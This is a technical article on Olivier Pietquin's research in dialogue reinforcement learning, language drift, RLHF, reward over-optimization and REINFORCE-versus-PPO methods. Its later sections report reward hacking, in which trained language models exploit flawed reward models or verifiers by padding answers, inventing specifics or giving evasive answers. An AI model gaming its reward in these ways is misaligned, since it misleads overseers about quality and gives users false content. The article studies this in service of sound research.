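# Olivier Pietquin on reinforcement learning from human feedback and preference learning

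## Pietquin's career and the problem of learning from human feedback

Olivier Pietquin is a researcher in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. Much of Pietquin's work concerns systems that talk to people, where no such rules exist, so a person has to judge whether the conversation went well or a model has to estimate that person's judgment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) addresses the same difficulty by training a language model to score well on a reward learned from people's judgments. Nearly all of Pietquin's papers have several authors, who share credit for the ideas.

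Pietquin studied electrical engineering, earned a doctorate at the Faculty of Engineering in Mons, Belgium, and became a professor of signal processing and machine learning in France, according to his Earth Species Project staff page. *Statistical User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Pietquin, 2012) lists him at the engineering school Supélec in Metz, and he later held a post in Lille. He joined DeepMind as a research scientist in 2016 and was later the first person Google Brain hired in France, where he led research in reinforcement learning and speech processing.

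The only source for the later dates is *Olivier Pietquin*, a page in the business directory The Org. It lists him at Google from February 2018 to December 2023, then at Cohere, a Canadian language model company, for a year as director of reinforcement learning and interaction research. It also says he started at the Earth Species Project, a non-profit that applies machine learning to animal communication, in September 2023, so this job overlapped with the other two. He has also worked on exploration, mean field games (games with a very large number of players) and audio generation.

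### Dialogue as a decision problem

A telephone service that books appointments can be trained with reinforcement learning. The speech recogniser gets some of the caller's words wrong, so the system has only an estimate of what the caller wants, such as probably Tuesday but perhaps Thursday. That estimate is the state. The action is the system's next utterance, which might ask again, confirm Tuesday or offer a slot. The reward comes at the end of the call and depends on whether an appointment was booked. The policy is the rule for choosing the next action, and training adjusts it so that more calls end in a booking. This takes planning, because a confirmation that adds a turn now may prevent the call from failing later.

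In *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (2017), Strub, de Vries and colleagues, with Pietquin as last author, give several reasons why copying recordings of good conversations is not enough. A model that learns only to predict the next utterance has no representation of the goal, and its small errors accumulate over a conversation. There are also so many more possible conversations than recorded ones that the model soon reaches a situation missing from the recordings.

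Trial and error avoids these problems but needs a great many trials. For example, El Asri, Lemonnier and colleagues (2014), in *NASTIA*, built a French appointment service and tested three negotiation strategies on 385 people, who held 1,734 conversations with it, filled in a questionnaire after each and marked each out of ten. The best strategy completed the task 92% of the time, against 81% for the best of the earlier systems, and its average mark was 8.28 against 7.40. A companion paper, *DINASTI* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2014), reports that the learning system had an average of 4.45 decisions to make per conversation, or about 7,700 in total. That is enough to compare three strategies but very little for a system that has to discover one, and real callers would have to deal with its bad early attempts.

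So researchers wrote programs to play the caller. A simulated user has a goal, answers the system's questions in line with it, and can hold as many conversations as needed. Pietquin writes in the 2012 position paper that simulation began as a way to assess dialogue systems before their release, and that from the late 1990s researchers also used it to optimise them. In an earlier paper in French, Pietquin (2005) used a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities, to simulate both the user's behaviour and the errors of speech understanding, and trained a form-filling system on these simulations. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) write in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* that researchers hoped to build systems that learn a good dialogue strategy from interaction.

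However, the system learns what works on the simulator. Ten years after that survey, El Asri, He and Suleman (2016), in *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, still called simulation essential for getting enough data, but they had many complaints about existing simulators. Some ignored the history of the conversation, while others could express only one intention per turn or worked in only one domain.

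Naver Labs Europe hosts an undated seminar abstract from Pietquin's time in Lille, in which he argues that interactive systems mostly consist of modules that learned from fixed batches of data. Learning with a live person in the loop remains unsolved, he writes, because it raises the problems of non-stationarity (people change their behaviour as they get used to a system), subjective evaluation, risk aversion and safe exploration. He proposed to address some of these with reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from observed behaviour. General searches under Pietquin's name turn up no public statement on AI risk or governance.

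### GuessWhat?! and what task success leaves out

The 2017 paper by Strub and co-authors moved the set-up from choosing among prepared utterances to choosing words. It used a game that de Vries, Pietquin and colleagues had designed in *GuessWhat?!* (2016). Two players see the same picture. One of them, the oracle, knows which object is the target, and the other asks yes-or-no questions and then picks from a list of the objects. Crowd workers played 155,280 of these games on 66,537 images, and the data came with an obvious measure of success, which free conversation lacks.

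Strub and colleagues first trained three networks to imitate the human games: a questioner, an oracle, and a guesser that reads the finished dialogue and picks an object. Then they froze the oracle and the guesser and let the questioner play with them. The state was the picture plus everything said so far, the action was the next word from a vocabulary of nearly 5,000, and the reward was one if the guesser picked the right object and zero otherwise. The questioner learned by REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, which raises the probability of sampled words in proportion to the reward they lead to. Training ran for 80 passes over the training images with one game per image, for a total of more than three million games, too many for people to have played.

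On pictures the system had not seen, its score rose from 45.0% to 62.0%. The paper expresses these scores as a share of human performance, and puts the human success rate at 84.4%. Nine points is a fairer estimate of the gain than 17, because the supervised questioner reached 53.0% when it searched for its most probable question instead of sampling words one at a time. The trained questioner also learned to stop after about four questions, though the reward did not penalise asking more.

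Reinforcement learning also reduced the number of different words in the questioner's output, from 2,893 to 1,194 when both versions sampled their words, and some questions became ungrammatical, such as "Is a glove ?" in the published samples. The supervised model also lacked variety when it searched for its most probable questions, using only 512 different words and often repeating the same question. The reinforcement-learned policy adapted to its simulated partner, the oracle network, by asking more about object categories and simple positions such as left and right, which, according to the paper, the oracle could be expected to answer correctly.

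Strub and co-authors had argued that their reward, task completion, measured exactly what they wanted, so there should be no gap for the system to exploit. They contrasted it with BLEU, a score for word overlap with a human translation, which earlier work had used to train translation systems and which only approximates what a reader would think. But the guesser that decided whether the task was complete picked the wrong object 36.2% of the time on the test set, and the reward had no term for whether a person would find the questions well formed. Both problems matter once the system has to talk to someone other than the networks it trained with.

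### Language drift

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), co-authored by Strub and Pietquin, is about this side effect. Language drift is the gradual loss of ordinary grammar and meaning in a system that trains only to complete a task. It can be structural, as when "is it a cat?" shrinks to "is cat?", semantic, when a word comes to mean something else, or functional, when the words no longer match what the system does next. Drift happens because two networks that train together can communicate in any code they share, and it doesn't have to be English.

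They measured drift with a translation game. One network translates French captions into English, a second translates that English into German, and the reward depends only on the German. Because the captions also exist in English, the BLEU score for the English measures drift, while the BLEU score for the German measures task performance.

| Training after the initial supervised stage | German BLEU (the task) | English BLEU (the language) |
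|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 29.4 |
| Task score, English speaker frozen | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| Task score only | 27.1 | 14.5 |
| Task score plus imitation of human text | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 |

Training on the task alone raised the German score by more than 11 points and halved the English score. (The paper's main text gives a smaller English loss of 10.2 points; the table above follows its appendix, which reports each run at its best German score.) For a caption about children digging holes in the dirt, the drifted network wrote that they "dig holes in the planplanplan", followed by a row of full stops, and the German network had adapted to such input.

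Seeded iterated learning takes its idea from research on how languages pass from one generation to the next. It works in a cycle:

1. Copy the current network, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the task for a while (4,000 steps in the translation game), during which it improves and begins to drift.
3. Have the teacher translate a set of captions, and train the student briefly (200 steps) to imitate the results.
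4. Let the receiving network adjust to the new student, then start again.

The third step is deliberately short, because a student with little time to imitate should pick up the regular patterns in the teacher's output but not its idiosyncrasies. Two checks support this explanation. In most cycles, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's. And when the experimenters stopped the cycle partway and returned to plain task training, the English score started to fall at once, so the method had held drift back only while it was running.

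The advantage of seeded iterated learning over the alternatives is smaller than the headline comparison suggests. The fourth row of the table shows an older method, supervised self-play, which keeps training on human text alongside the task. With a well-chosen weight on the human text, it came within a point of seeded iterated learning on German and was slightly ahead on English. Its weakness is that someone has to find a weight high enough to keep the language from drifting but low enough not to hurt performance on the task. A small test with 22 people confirmed that readers disliked the drifted English but did not settle the order of the other methods. Seeded iterated learning also sometimes produced nonsense, such as "a man that the datawall of the datad" for a man climbing a rock wall.

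*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from the same group, reported weaknesses in both methods. Supervised self-play could collapse late in training, while seeded iterated learning produced a model that assigned lower probability to real human text. The paper combined the two. Each approach added a pressure towards language as people use it, which the reward did not account for.

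### The three stages of RLHF

RLHF has the same structure with different parts. Pietquin was by then presenting the two subjects together. On 16 September he gave a two-hour tutorial, "RL and Language: long story short", at EWRL (2023), the European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning in Brussels. Pirenne (2025) lays out the standard method in *Reinforcement learning and Large Language Models*, a set of course slides from Liège, and credits the tutorial as their inspiration.

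In the first stage, which is supervised, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text and then to imitate good answers. A copy of the resulting model is kept unchanged as the reference model.

In the second stage people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and their choices train a reward model, which gives any single answer a numerical score. The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

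P(answer A beats answer B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of winning. With a lead of one point, A should win about 73% of the time, and with a lead of three points, about 95%. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so the scores have no natural zero. The model cannot represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, though groups of people sometimes have them.

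The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as REINFORCE or PPO (a more elaborate policy gradient method) adjusts the model towards higher scores. The reward model now does the job that the simulated user did in dialogue research. It is tireless, it stands in for people who are not there, and it is wrong in places. Left to itself the third stage would drift just as the translation networks did, so the objective contains a deduction, the KL penalty. For a given prompt, with π for the policy, π_ref for the reference model and R(y) for the score of answer y, the quantity to maximise is

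J(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation is over answers that π itself produces. The KL divergence is the average, over those same answers, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts its probability on answers the reference model thought unlikely.

This objective has an exact solution. Put both terms under one average and it becomes

J(π) = −β E[ log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)) ) ]

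The denominator is a list of positive weights, one for each possible answer. Divide them by their sum Z and they form a probability distribution; call it π*. Then J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and vanishes only when π equals π*. So the best policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)

The formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. The smaller β is, the more the reward changes the probabilities. If one answer scores exactly β higher than another, its odds against that answer rise by a factor of about 2.7. Suppose the reference model gives a dull answer a probability of 90% and a better one 10%, and the better one scores one point higher. The better answer's probability rises to only 11% with β at 10, to 23% with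 β at 1, and to almost 100% with β at 0.1. An answer with zero probability under the reference model never appears, whatever its score.

The penalty also protects against errors in the reward model. Suppose the reference model would produce a nonsensical answer once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly scores that answer two points above every sensible one. With β at 1, the best policy gives the nonsensical answer about seven times in a million. With β at 0.1, the factor is e to the power 20, or roughly 485 million, and the best policy gives that answer more than 99% of the time. The optimisation has correctly found the maximum of a mistaken score. This is reward over-optimization, in which the score of an imperfect reward model rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls. A large β prevents this, but it holds back good departures from the reference model along with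 bad ones. The formula alone can't determine the right β, because that depends on how far the reward can be trusted.

The choice of reference model also matters. Lu and colleagues tried a KL penalty of this form in the translation game, and it did worse than no protection on both the German and the English. They attributed this to the part of the penalty that rewards randomness in the output. Without that part, the method beat plain task training but still drifted more than seeded iterated learning. Their reference was a separate small network that was trained on image captions and scored the English without access to the French. It could measure whether a sentence resembled a caption, but not whether it was a translation. In RLHF, the reference model is the policy's own starting point and receives the same prompt. This makes it a much better anchor, though it can only pull the policy back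 towards what the model already did.

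## Rewards from demonstrations, text classifiers and listeners

A KL penalty limits the damage from a mistaken reward but doesn't correct the reward. Papers that Pietquin co-wrote between 2017 and 2024 took their training signal from expert demonstrations, a text classifier and people listening to music. Each of these signals misses something, and a policy trained on one for long enough tends to exploit what it misses.

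### Demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an expert acts well according to some unknown reward, and estimates that reward from the expert's behaviour. A system can then train on the estimated reward, even in situations the expert never faced.

Demonstrations can also help when the reward is available but learning from it is slow. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) trained a system called DQfD on 42 Atari games, using each game's score and recordings of a human player. DQfD is a network that estimates a Q-value for every possible action, which is the expected total reward after taking that action in the current situation. It usually takes the action with the highest Q-value.

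Before DQfD plays at all, it makes 750,000 updates on the recordings alone. Each update reduces a sum of four losses:

J = J₁ + J₁₀ + J_E + 0.00001 J_L2

J₁ compares the Q-value of the player's action with the reward that followed plus the best Q-value available one step later. J₁₀ makes the same comparison over ten steps, so that a reward late in the game affects earlier Q-values sooner. J_L2 discourages large network weights, to stop the network from memorising a small set of recordings. J_E is the margin term:

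J_E = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the player's action in situation s, and l is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the player jumped, and the network gives jumping a Q-value of 5.0 and moving left, the next-highest action, 4.5. Adding the margin raises moving left to 5.3, so the loss is 0.3. The loss is zero only when the Q-value of jumping is at least 0.8 higher than that of every other action.

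DQfD needs this ranking because the recordings contain only the actions the player took. The Q-values of the other actions are therefore arbitrary, and some will be too high. J₁ and J₁₀ both use the highest Q-value in a later situation, so they would spread these errors to the Q-values of earlier situations. The margin term prevents this by keeping the Q-values of untried actions below that of the action the player chose. It applies only to the recordings, so once DQfD starts playing, it can learn from its own games that another action is better.

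The recordings were small, with between 5,574 and 75,472 steps per game. Even so, over its first million steps DQfD outscored a similar system without demonstrations on 41 of the 42 games, and the other system needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD beat the player's best recorded score in 14 games but failed to beat the player's worst score in 13. A network that only imitated the player did worse than the player in every game. DQfD also set records for a learning system in 11 games.

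Hester and colleagues also put the game's own score on a logarithmic scale. Earlier systems had capped every reward at 1, so in the game Private Eye an action worth 25,000 points counted the same as one worth 10. On the logarithmic scale, it counts for about four times as much.

Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, built the reward from demonstrations alone. Many earlier methods train an adversary, a second network that learns to tell the system's behaviour from the expert's, and reward the system when the adversary mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. The two networks keep changing in response to each other, which can make training unstable. This method instead matches the system's situation and action at each step to the nearest demonstrated step still available, and gives a higher reward the closer the match. Each demonstrated step can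 take only a limited share of the matches, so the system can't collect reward by repeating one good moment. On six simulated bodies, the method did better than a leading adversarial method on four, equally well on one and worse on one. It also taught a simulated humanoid to run using only every twentieth step of a single demonstration. The demonstrations came from trained systems rather than people. The method also needs someone to supply a measure of distance, which is fairly easy for joint angles and speeds but much harder for sentences, where changing one word can reverse the meaning.

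### A classifier that checks summaries

Models can also learn unwanted behavior from demonstrations. XSum, a dataset of about 200,000 BBC news articles, uses the opening sentence of each article as a summary of the rest. Opening sentences often contain facts that the rest of the article does not repeat, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details.

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, took the reward from a classifier instead. The classifier estimates the probability that a document entails a summary, meaning that the summary follows from what the document says. It is an 11-billion-parameter version of the language model T5, trained to recognise entailment on general datasets, so nobody had to collect judgments of summaries. The policy, also a T5 model, writes a whole summary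 and receives the logarithm of this probability as its reward. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the supervised summariser it started from. Two versions of the policy differed in the weight of this penalty and in how randomly they sampled words.

The table gives results for the largest model. The classifier's figures cover the whole XSum test set, while the human figures come from 100 articles, with three people rating each summary.

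| Training | Supported, per classifier | Supported, per people | Salient, per people | Concise, per people | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Supervised, unsupported examples removed | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, stronger penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, weaker penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |

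The human ratings are better evidence than the first column, because the classifier used there also supplied the reward. They show that the share of supported summaries doubled. The original BBC sentences, which the model had first imitated, scored only 23.6% on the same question, well below the trained model. But the classifier accepted nearly 95% of the best model's summaries, while people accepted under 57%. Part of this gap arises because raters were told to answer no for any slight deviation. The rest comes from errors the classifier misses. Of 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 had added a name, number, place or role, such as a job title for a man whose job the article never mentioned. The classifier had accepted most of these, perhaps because it had learned the facts in its own training.

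The summaries also lost detail. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the model had left something out, such as the offence for which two people had been arrested. In 13 it had become vaguer, so that astronauts who "landed in Florida" had merely "returned to Earth". Omitting details makes errors easier to avoid. Raters didn't seem to mind the omissions in the large model's summaries, as the salience column shows. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, omitted much more and cut its summaries to half the length of the originals. The reward had no term for information, so only the KL penalty discouraged this, and a small reference model may not distinguish good summaries from bad ones well enough for the penalty to work.

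Roit and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier RLHF system trained on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The classifier accepted 99.4% of their model's summaries and 94.6% of the RLHF system's. On a separate measure, which uses questions and answers to check facts, their model scored 77.6 and the RLHF system 74.2. These results show an advantage only in accuracy, while people who compare summaries also judge coverage and style.

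### Listeners' choices

There is no ready-made classifier for musical quality. In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) started from MusicLM, a Google model that turns text descriptions into audio, and asked its users to judge the music. The paper credits Pietquin with supervision and a part in the initial design.

Users of a public website typed a description, received two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to the one they preferred. They got no instructions on what to listen for, because the researchers wanted to capture their overall taste. After discarding choices by people who had not played both clips, the researchers had 300,000 comparisons. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025) describes this as the largest known dataset of its kind. It is private, however, so outsiders can't check the reward model or train a better one.

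There are three trained versions, all using REINFORCE with a KL penalty and a learned baseline (an estimate of the expected reward, which the algorithm subtracts from the actual reward):

- MusicRL-R trains on two narrower rewards. One measures how well the audio matches the description, and the other predicts the sound-quality score that human raters would give.
- MusicRL-U trains on a reward model of the users' choices.
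- MusicRL-RU starts from MusicRL-R and then trains briefly on the users' reward model.

Experienced listeners compared the versions on 101 descriptions, with three ratings for each pair of clips. Leaving out ties, they preferred MusicRL-R to the original MusicLM 83% of the time, MusicRL-U 74% and MusicRL-RU 87%. MusicRL-RU also beat MusicRL-R (66%) and MusicRL-U (62%). So the users' choices added information that the narrower rewards lacked, although on their own they did no better than those rewards.

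The reward model trained on users' choices was weak. It picked the user's favourite in 60% of 15,000 comparisons held back from training, where guessing would give 50%. Members of the research team did no better at predicting 156 of the choices. Earlier work on summaries found that people agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. Tastes in music vary, so a single score for each clip has to average over them.

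It is also unclear why users preferred one clip to another. They chose the clip that better matched the description only 51.6% of the time, and the clip with the higher predicted sound quality 53.3% of the time. When the reward model heard only three to five seconds of a clip, its accuracy fell to 56%, which suggests that users partly liked how the music developed. Cideron and colleagues call the rest of the appeal musicality, but they can't say what it consists of.

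A weak reward model doesn't support much optimisation. Training raised the average score on the users' reward model by about three points, from −1.5 to over 1.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model with a three-point lead should win about 95% of comparisons, well above the 74% that MusicRL-U achieved. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since different people judged the music and the researchers chose an early version of the model that may not have gained the full three points. They stopped early because over-optimisation set in after fewer than 2,000 training steps, whereas the other two rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimise. They decided when to stop by looking at the scores and listening to the music.

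Cideron and colleagues also acknowledge that the public supplied the preferences but selected raters judged the results, so the experiment doesn't establish that users liked the new models better. They add that the clips users compared came from a different version of MusicLM, so the reward model had to score music unlike the music it had learned from. They suggest collecting new comparisons as the model changes.

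### Reward over-optimization

In both the summaries and the music, the score kept rising after it had stopped being a good guide to quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates a regularity that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023. As the policy moves away from the reference model, its true quality first rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then falls. The turning point is hard to locate outside an experiment, because nobody can observe true quality directly.

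In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Rita, Strub and colleagues, with Pietquin as last author, argue that researchers have concentrated on restraining the policy and neglected the reward. Finding a good weight for the KL penalty takes repeated training runs, because its effect is hard to predict. They propose to keep the reward model but to stop maximising its score. For a prompt x with a demonstration y_d, the policy's answer y earns

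R_CfD(x, y) = −(R(x, y) − R(x, y_d))²

If the demonstration scores 4, an answer that also scores 4 gets the maximum reward, zero. An answer that scores 9 because of a fault in the reward model gets −25. This training uses only the demonstration's score, not its words, so the policy can write something quite different.

The main test was summarizing Reddit posts. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model, and the demonstrations were about 22,000 summaries that annotators had preferred to an alternative. A larger language model graded the policy's summaries for success, factual accuracy, naturalness and wordiness. The last column adds up how far those grades were from the demonstrations' grades.

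| Training | Reward model score | Length (tokens) | Difference from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | – |
| None | 0.45 | 115 | 1.11 |
| Maximise the score | 5.64 | 95 | 0.75 |
| Match the demonstrations' score | 4.17 | 138 | 0.76 |
| Maximise the score, with a tuned length penalty | 4.68 | 50 | 0.30 |
| Match the demonstrations' score and length | 4.23 | 39 | 0.30 |

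Matching the score alone produced summaries that had the right score but were more than three times as long as the demonstrations. With length as a second target, the method came as close to the demonstrations as the best conventional run, without a search for the right weight on length. It saved effort more than it improved quality. This experiment doesn't show whether the method prevents the harm that maximising a score can cause, because maximising the score did no obvious harm here, which Rita and colleagues attribute to a good reward model. In a separate experiment with film reviews, maximising a sentiment score did produce unnatural text, and both matching the demonstrations and using a well-chosen KL penalty avoided this.

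The method needs a demonstration for every training prompt, and it treats the demonstration's score as a target. An answer that deserves a higher score is penalised as much as one that falls short by the same amount. DQfD could start from its demonstrations and then outperform the player who gave them, because the game's score was reliable enough to maximise. Rita and colleagues give up the chance to outperform the demonstrations to protect against a reward they don't trust.

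More recent work finds that over-optimization persists when much stronger models supply the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions. A second model, the verifier, checked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Three stronger models checked the verifier's work. On the medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak verifier, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

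Even the strong verifier did not solve the problem, because the lists of criteria were incomplete. The three judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the medical questions when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. About 90% of the weight in the lists went to things an answer should contain, and very little to errors or padding, so the answers became longer and included more false claims. The entailment reward had the opposite effect, because it penalised unsupported statements and so led to shorter, vaguer summaries. The judges in this study were all language models, and each set-up had only one training run.

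Cideron and colleagues suggested, for music, retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), such retraining reduced over-optimization with each round but never eliminated it, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that policies learned to supply whatever a given reward model favoured but could not verify, inventing specifics with one reward model and giving evasive answers with another. Frequent random checks against a better reward, with small penalties, improved quality, but rare checks with large penalties barely helped, even though the expected penalty was the same.

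## Back to Basics: REINFORCE in place of PPO

RLHF needs an algorithm to turn the reward model's scores into changes to the policy. Early systems mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers had tested on simulated robots and video games. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that PPO solves problems that hardly arise with language models, and that REINFORCE, a simpler method from 1992, works better. Pietquin is one of the paper's eight authors, who all worked at Cohere or its research lab at the time.

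### How PPO works

REINFORCE estimates each policy update from a few samples, so its updates are noisy, or have high variance. It can also use each sample for only one update, because its formula assumes that the current policy produced the sample. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addressed both problems.

Against the noise, PPO trains a second network, the critic or value network, to predict how much reward is still to come. In RLHF each token (a word or part of a word) counts as an action and the text so far is the state, so the critic makes a new prediction after every token. A formula called generalized advantage estimation (GAE) turns these predictions into an advantage for each token, which measures how much better things went than expected:

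A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …, where δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

V is the critic's prediction, r_t is the reward for token t, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose an answer has two tokens. The critic predicts 2.0 from the prompt alone and 2.5 after the first token, but the finished answer receives a reward of 1.0. With λ at 0, the first token's advantage is +0.5, because the prediction went up by that amount. With λ at 1, it is −1.0, because the final reward was 1.0 below the critic's initial prediction. A low λ reduces noise by relying on the critic. But if the critic is wrong, the updates are wrong on average, an error called bias that more samples don't fix.

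To get more from each batch of samples, PPO takes several update steps on it, and limits how far they can go by clipping. For a token with advantage A, it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. With ε at 0.2, a good token that had a probability of 10% brings no further gain once it passes 12%. Schulman and colleagues tried this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without.

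PPO is computationally demanding for a language model. It may require keeping four large networks in memory at once: the policy and the critic, which are both being trained, plus the reward model and the reference model.

Pietquin had earlier co-written a large study of such methods, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk et al., 2020). He and his co-authors varied more than 50 design choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five tasks with simulated bodies. They recommended a λ of 0.9 and PPO's clipped objective, which did best on four of the five tasks. The plain policy gradient did worse on every task, probably because it cannot handle samples from an older version of the policy. The importance of the initial policy surprised them most. Starting with smaller weights in the policy's last layer improved the score on the humanoid by 66%.

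### Why a language model might need less

Ahmadian and colleagues also base their argument on the initial policy. RLHF begins with a model that already writes sensible answers, whereas a robot controller usually begins with random behaviour. They tested a supervised Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and found that, after the first token of an answer, it typically gave about 60% of the probability to a single next token and over 90% to the top 16. They infer that updates will be fairly consistent from sample to sample, so it isn't worth accepting bias to reduce noise in the updates. The evidence is indirect because they measured the spread of the probabilities, not the noise itself.

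Their second point is that the whole answer can count as one action, so training doesn't need a network to predict the value of a partial answer. The reward model scores only finished answers, and the only reward for each token before the last is its share of the KL penalty. The next state is also fully predictable, because it is just the old text plus the chosen token.

To test the first point, they trained PPO with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with each increase up to λ = 1, where the critic introduces no bias. Even at λ = 0.95, the estimate for the first token of a 60-token answer gives the final outcome a weight of only 0.95 to the power 59, or about 5%, and the rest depends on the critic's predictions along the way.

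Clipping was active less than 5% of the time, and removing it made no meaningful difference. However, the experiments used only two update steps per batch, so the policy had little chance to diverge from the one that generated the answers.

Earlier research seemed to contradict this. Ahmadian and colleagues list several papers as evidence that REINFORCE fails when there are many possible actions, but explain that those experiments began from random or weak policies. One is a later version of *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Quispe and colleagues, 2021), which Pietquin also co-wrote. Their method, TrufLL, learns to ask questions about pictures without first imitating human questions. A general language model limits each choice of word to the plausible ones. With a vocabulary of 14,810 words, training from scratch without this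 help produced a question with the intended answer 1% of the time, compared with 34% for TrufLL. A policy that had imitated human questions scored 38%, and 41% after reinforcement learning. These results support the importance of a good start, but they are not evidence against REINFORCE, because Martin and colleagues used PPO throughout.

### REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO

For a prompt x and a sampled answer y, REINFORCE changes the policy in the direction

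(R(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

and averages this over the samples. Here R(x, y) is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for that answer. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes the answer more probable, and b is the baseline, for which a running average of past rewards will do. Without a baseline, if every reward is positive, each update pushes up whatever the policy happened to sample, including the poor answers. Subtracting b introduces no bias. The probabilities of all answers always sum to one, so the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the policy's own answers is zero, and multiplying it by b still gives zero.

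A running average takes no account of the prompt, and some prompts earn lower rewards than others whatever the policy writes. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed in 2019, samples k answers to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

(1/k) Σ_i [R(x, y_i) − (1/(k−1)) Σ_{j≠i} R(x, y_j)] ∇ log π(y_i | x)

The formula in *Back to Basics* has a misprint, j ≠ k under the inner sum. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct version. RLOO leaves an answer's own reward out of its baseline, so the gradient estimate remains unbiased. With two samples, it raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one in proportion to the gap between their rewards. Pietquin's later papers adapt this idea to stored answers.

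Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also samples a group of answers and has no critic. It subtracts the average of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Here are both methods on four answers with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6:

| Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| 2 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
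| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | +4.00 | +1.60 |

Within one prompt the two columns differ only by a constant factor, but the division matters when a batch contains many prompts. Suppose the rewards for another prompt are 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1. RLOO gives the best answer an advantage of 0.13. GRPO gives it 1.41, nearly as much as it gives the answer that was three points above its group's average, even though a difference of 0.1 may be just noise in the reward model. With four answers, GRPO's advantages can't exceed about 1.7, so Hu and colleagues overstate the problem when they warn that the advantages explode if rewards are nearly equal. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping and applies the same advantage to every token in an answer.

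### The results and the weak PPO baseline

Ahmadian and colleagues used the TL;DR dataset, which contains summaries of Reddit posts, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH). The policies started from two open models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those in the dataset. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the trained model won and the average length of the Llama models' answers.

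| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Length on HH, Llama (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RAFT, four samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
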